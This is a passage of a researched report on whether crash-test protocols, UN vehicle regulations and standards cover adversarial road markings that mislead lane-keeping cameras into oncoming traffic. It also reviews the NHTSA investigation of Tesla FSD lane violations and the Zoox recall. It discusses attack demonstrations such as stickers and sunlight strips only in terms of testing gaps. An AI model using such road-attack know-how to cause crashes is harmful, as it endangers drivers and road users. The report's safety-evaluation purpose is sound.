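The Euro NCAP test includes nothing designed to mislead the camera. The lane markings follow a UN standard, the surface near the test lane has no large cracks, manhole covers or reflective studs, and only the tested car may cast a strong shadow across the test area. These conditions make results comparable between cars, but they exclude most of what attackers use, including strips of sunlight inside a shadow.

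Euro NCAP awards points for coping with less ideal conditions, which it calls robustness layers. One layer varies the colour, width and type of the lane lines, but it applies only to the road-edge test. The corresponding layer for oncoming vehicles varies the other vehicle's appearance. So the protocol doesn't pair an oncoming car with unusual lane lines, let alone deliberately false ones. Rain, darkness and glare count in the oncoming-vehicle tests, but for these the manufacturer normally supplies data from real driving instead of repeating the test on the track.

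The cause of the drift also differs. In the official test, the robot steers the car off course while the camera has a clear view of a normal lane, whereas in a road attack the system itself steers off course because it has misdetected the lane. Emergency lane keeping that relies on the same lane detection could fail to activate, for the same reason that the lane departure warning did not activate in the Camry trial. A version that tracks the oncoming vehicle independently might still intervene. Both versions could pass the official test, so a buyer can't tell from a pass which one the car has.

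Euro NCAP covers lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control in a separate protocol for assisted driving. Its lane-departure protocol requires testers to switch lane centering off, so the results apply only to the emergency function.

To adapt the test to road attacks, a laboratory could leave lane centering on and let a patch cause the drift. Timing the dummy would be harder because the car's response to a patch, unlike the robot's path, isn't known in advance. The laboratory would have to drive over the patch several times without the dummy to measure the drift, then time the dummy to match. The drift would probably vary more between runs with a real car than it did in the simulated barrier scene.

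The oncoming-car test has 24 combinations of speed and drift. The manufacturer predicts the result of each one, and the laboratory checks up to five with physical runs. Euro NCAP picks these at random from the combinations where the manufacturer claims some performance. Avoiding oncoming cars is worth 2.5 of the protocol's 20 points and avoiding oncoming motorcycles another 2.5, so a car can lose all five points and still score well on the rest.

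### UN regulations and the choice of road

Euro NCAP ratings inform buyers, while UN vehicle regulations determine which cars manufacturers may sell in the countries that apply them. The basic lane-keeping test for supervised systems is in UN Regulation 79, on steering, and requires no other vehicle. The car drives through a bend and passes if it crosses no lane marking and its sideways motion doesn't change too abruptly.

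Regulation 79 also has a test for emergency steering, an optional feature. In that test, a second vehicle in the adjacent lane gets too close to the car. The manufacturer and the testing body agree on the details, so the second vehicle could be oncoming, but the regulation doesn't require it.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to a wider range of supervised systems and combines track tests with drives on public roads. A car may meet oncoming traffic on these drives, but an inspector can't arrange for a member of the public to drive past just as the car starts to drift, and trying to do so would be too dangerous.

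UN Regulation 157 allows systems that keep the lane without constant supervision to operate only on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and prohibit pedestrians and cyclists. This is a sensible way to prevent head-on crashes, although the car can still hit the barrier or a vehicle in the next lane. Because of this restriction, approval under the regulation provides no evidence about how the systems perform on two-way roads.

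ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, has a similar limit. It applies to limited-access highways and explicitly excludes cybersecurity, so deliberate attacks are outside its scope. A tester could still include a confusing mark on the road in the standard's group of scenarios about conditions that impair sensor perception.

### The new rules for automated driving

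On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that use a different approval system. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of UN vehicle documents, lists the UN Regulation as number 185.

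Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The law firm stresses that the draft did not set a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed technical regulation, which requires simulation, track tests and real-world driving, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use. The manufacturer must show that the system can perform the entire driving task safely.

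The safety case for a vehicle meant for two-way roads has to cover oncoming traffic. Because the manufacturer can choose evidence to suit the risks of its own system, it could also include a test that combines an oncoming truck with a misleading patch. But a safety case can be only as complete as its list of hazards. A manufacturer that never considers altered roads may produce a large amount of evidence that does not address them, unless the authority that reviews the case raises the question.

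In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the regulations the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as final proof that the technology works.

### Does a painted road count as a cyberattack?

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks before a vehicle type can get approval. It defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Whether that definition covers a patch on the road is debatable. The patch doesn't touch any component or send any message, and the camera works as designed. But the attacker deliberately exploits a weakness in the vehicle's software, and the patch can affect steering in the same way as a hacked command.

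The regulation's annex of threats mentions false messages, including false satellite-positioning signals, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. It does not mention false lane lines or printed patches.

The wording matters because the regulation attaches duties to the risks it covers:

- **It requires** an assessment of every threat in the annex and of any other relevant risk. The manufacturer must test whether its security measures work, and the approval authority must check a sample of them on a vehicle.
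- **It permits** the manufacturer to treat road attacks as a relevant risk and to test them by driving over a patch.
- **It does not mention** altered road surfaces, a driving test under attack or an oncoming vehicle.

Regulation 157 requires that cyberattacks do not impair the lane-keeping system, and compliance with Regulation 155 counts as proof. A system could therefore satisfy both regulations without being tested on a road with misleading marks.

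Many manufacturers organise their cybersecurity work around ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that describes a process and lets them choose the protections. Engineers list possible attacks, rate how much harm each could do and how difficult it would be, and decide how to handle the risk. Manipulated sensor input fits into this process, but the standard doesn't prescribe a driving test for it. The methods it suggests include penetration testing and feeding a component unexpected data.

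Engineers should consider hazards outside the lane when they rate harm. If they imagine a patch moving the car half a metre on an empty road, they may rate the harm as negligible, but the same movement could kill someone if a truck is approaching, which raises the risk rating. The standard requires engineers to rate the harm but leaves them to identify hazards such as the truck themselves.

### Teslas in opposing lanes

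Driving systems also enter oncoming lanes when nobody has altered the road. On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating traffic violations by Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that requires an attentive driver. About 2.88 million vehicles have the versions under investigation.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, groups the reports by type of violation:

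| Behaviour reported | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Driving straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows overlap because some complaints alleged more than one violation. NHTSA counted 58 incidents across all violation types, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Because these totals include other violations, they don't show how many crashes or injuries resulted from driving into oncoming traffic.

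In the opposing-lane row, some cars allegedly entered the wrong lane during or after a turn, while others crossed a double yellow line on a straight stretch or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. Companies file the crash reports under a federal order, so two of these cases probably involved a crash, but the document doesn't list what the cars hit.

NHTSA reports the opposing-lane cases only as allegations by complainants, companies and the media. It describes the six red-light crashes as events that happened, and it states that it has identified incidents in which FSD's commands led to traffic violations. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage, which may end with a recall, a deeper investigation or no action.

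By 3 December 2025, the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). This letter to Tesla doesn't break the numbers down by type of violation, so it is unclear whether the increase includes more opposing-lane cases. Publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of the new complaints.

The letter's list of required data is more useful. For every crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to cover what the system detected, including lane markings; whether those detections were correct and whether they conflicted with the map; which lane the system planned to use; and what the driver did. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

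An investigator could use such a timeline to distinguish a car that misread the lane lines from one that read them correctly and still chose the wrong lane. Only the first case resembles a road attack. Investigators could also use the answers to test the assumption that a supervising driver will correct the system in time. NHTSA noted that some cars appeared to change into an opposing lane while giving the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

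Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still open. A later article, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, mentions it without reporting an outcome. There appears to be no published finding on the opposing-lane allegations. NHTSA has upgraded a different FSD investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, to the more advanced stage of engineering analysis.

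### The Zoox recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, provides firmer evidence because it analysed its own vehicles' data and acknowledged the fault. On 26 August 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had identified 62 cases of its vehicles unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection. It reported these figures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which covers a recall of 332 vehicles.

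None of the 62 crossings led to a collision. The figure includes partial crossings, and the vehicle stopped in front of an oncoming lane in only some of them, though the report does not give the number. According to the regulator, cited in Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to recall 332 US vehicles over software error, NHTSA says* (2025), the danger is that a vehicle may cross the yellow centre line and drive into or stop in front of oncoming traffic.

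Counting lane departures would give 62 failures here, and counting collisions would give none. Neither count measures how dangerous the crossings were. Zoox would have to publish how far each vehicle intruded, how long it stayed there and how close the nearest oncoming vehicle came to show that. Location also matters, because NAVSIM's direction and lane-keeping checks ignore positions inside an intersection, where some of these crossings probably took place.

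According to NHTSA, Zoox identified several causes: the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, the route changed unexpectedly, and some vehicles made clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. None of these causes is a false lane line, so a defence that checked only the lane markings would have missed them. A check for oncoming vehicles before crossing the line might have helped in all three cases.

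Zoox corrected some of the behaviour with a software update on 7 November 2025 and more of it with a second update on 19 December, by which time it had updated every vehicle in use on public roads. The recall is complete, but this confirms only that the vehicles have the new software. Zoox said it would continue to monitor how they drive.

### Why the two records can't be compared

Zoox counted 62 crossings by 332 vehicles after searching its own data for every unnecessary crossing, however slight. The 18 complaints about 2.88 million Teslas came from drivers who noticed something, took it seriously and complained to the regulator. The Zoox count is tens of thousands of times higher per vehicle, mostly because the two numbers were collected so differently.

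Neither document gives the distance driven. The 2.88 million Teslas include cars whose owners rarely or never use FSD, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven with the system engaged. Even with that figure, complaints would give only a lower limit on how often the cars enter opposing lanes.

The records show that driving systems can end up in an oncoming lane, including at intersections and after turns, situations that most lane-centering tests leave out. This is a good reason to include oncoming vehicles in ordinary safety tests, regardless of how serious the threat from attackers is.

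The records from public roads don't help estimate how often an attack would succeed. A lane detector being misled by a patch and a program misjudging a double-parked van are different faults, and a system could be prone to one and almost immune to the other. Fixing the Zoox software may not have made it any more resistant to patches.

There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone maliciously altering a public road to make a driving system leave its lane. Researchers carried out the known demonstrations, such as Tencent's stickers and the trial with strips of sunlight. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but attacks could also go unnoticed, because a driver who complains about a sudden swerve has little reason to go back and photograph what looks like ordinary dirt or a road repair. Investigators would be more likely to discover an attack if several cars left their lane at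 the same spot, or if saved camera images showed a mark that was gone when someone checked.
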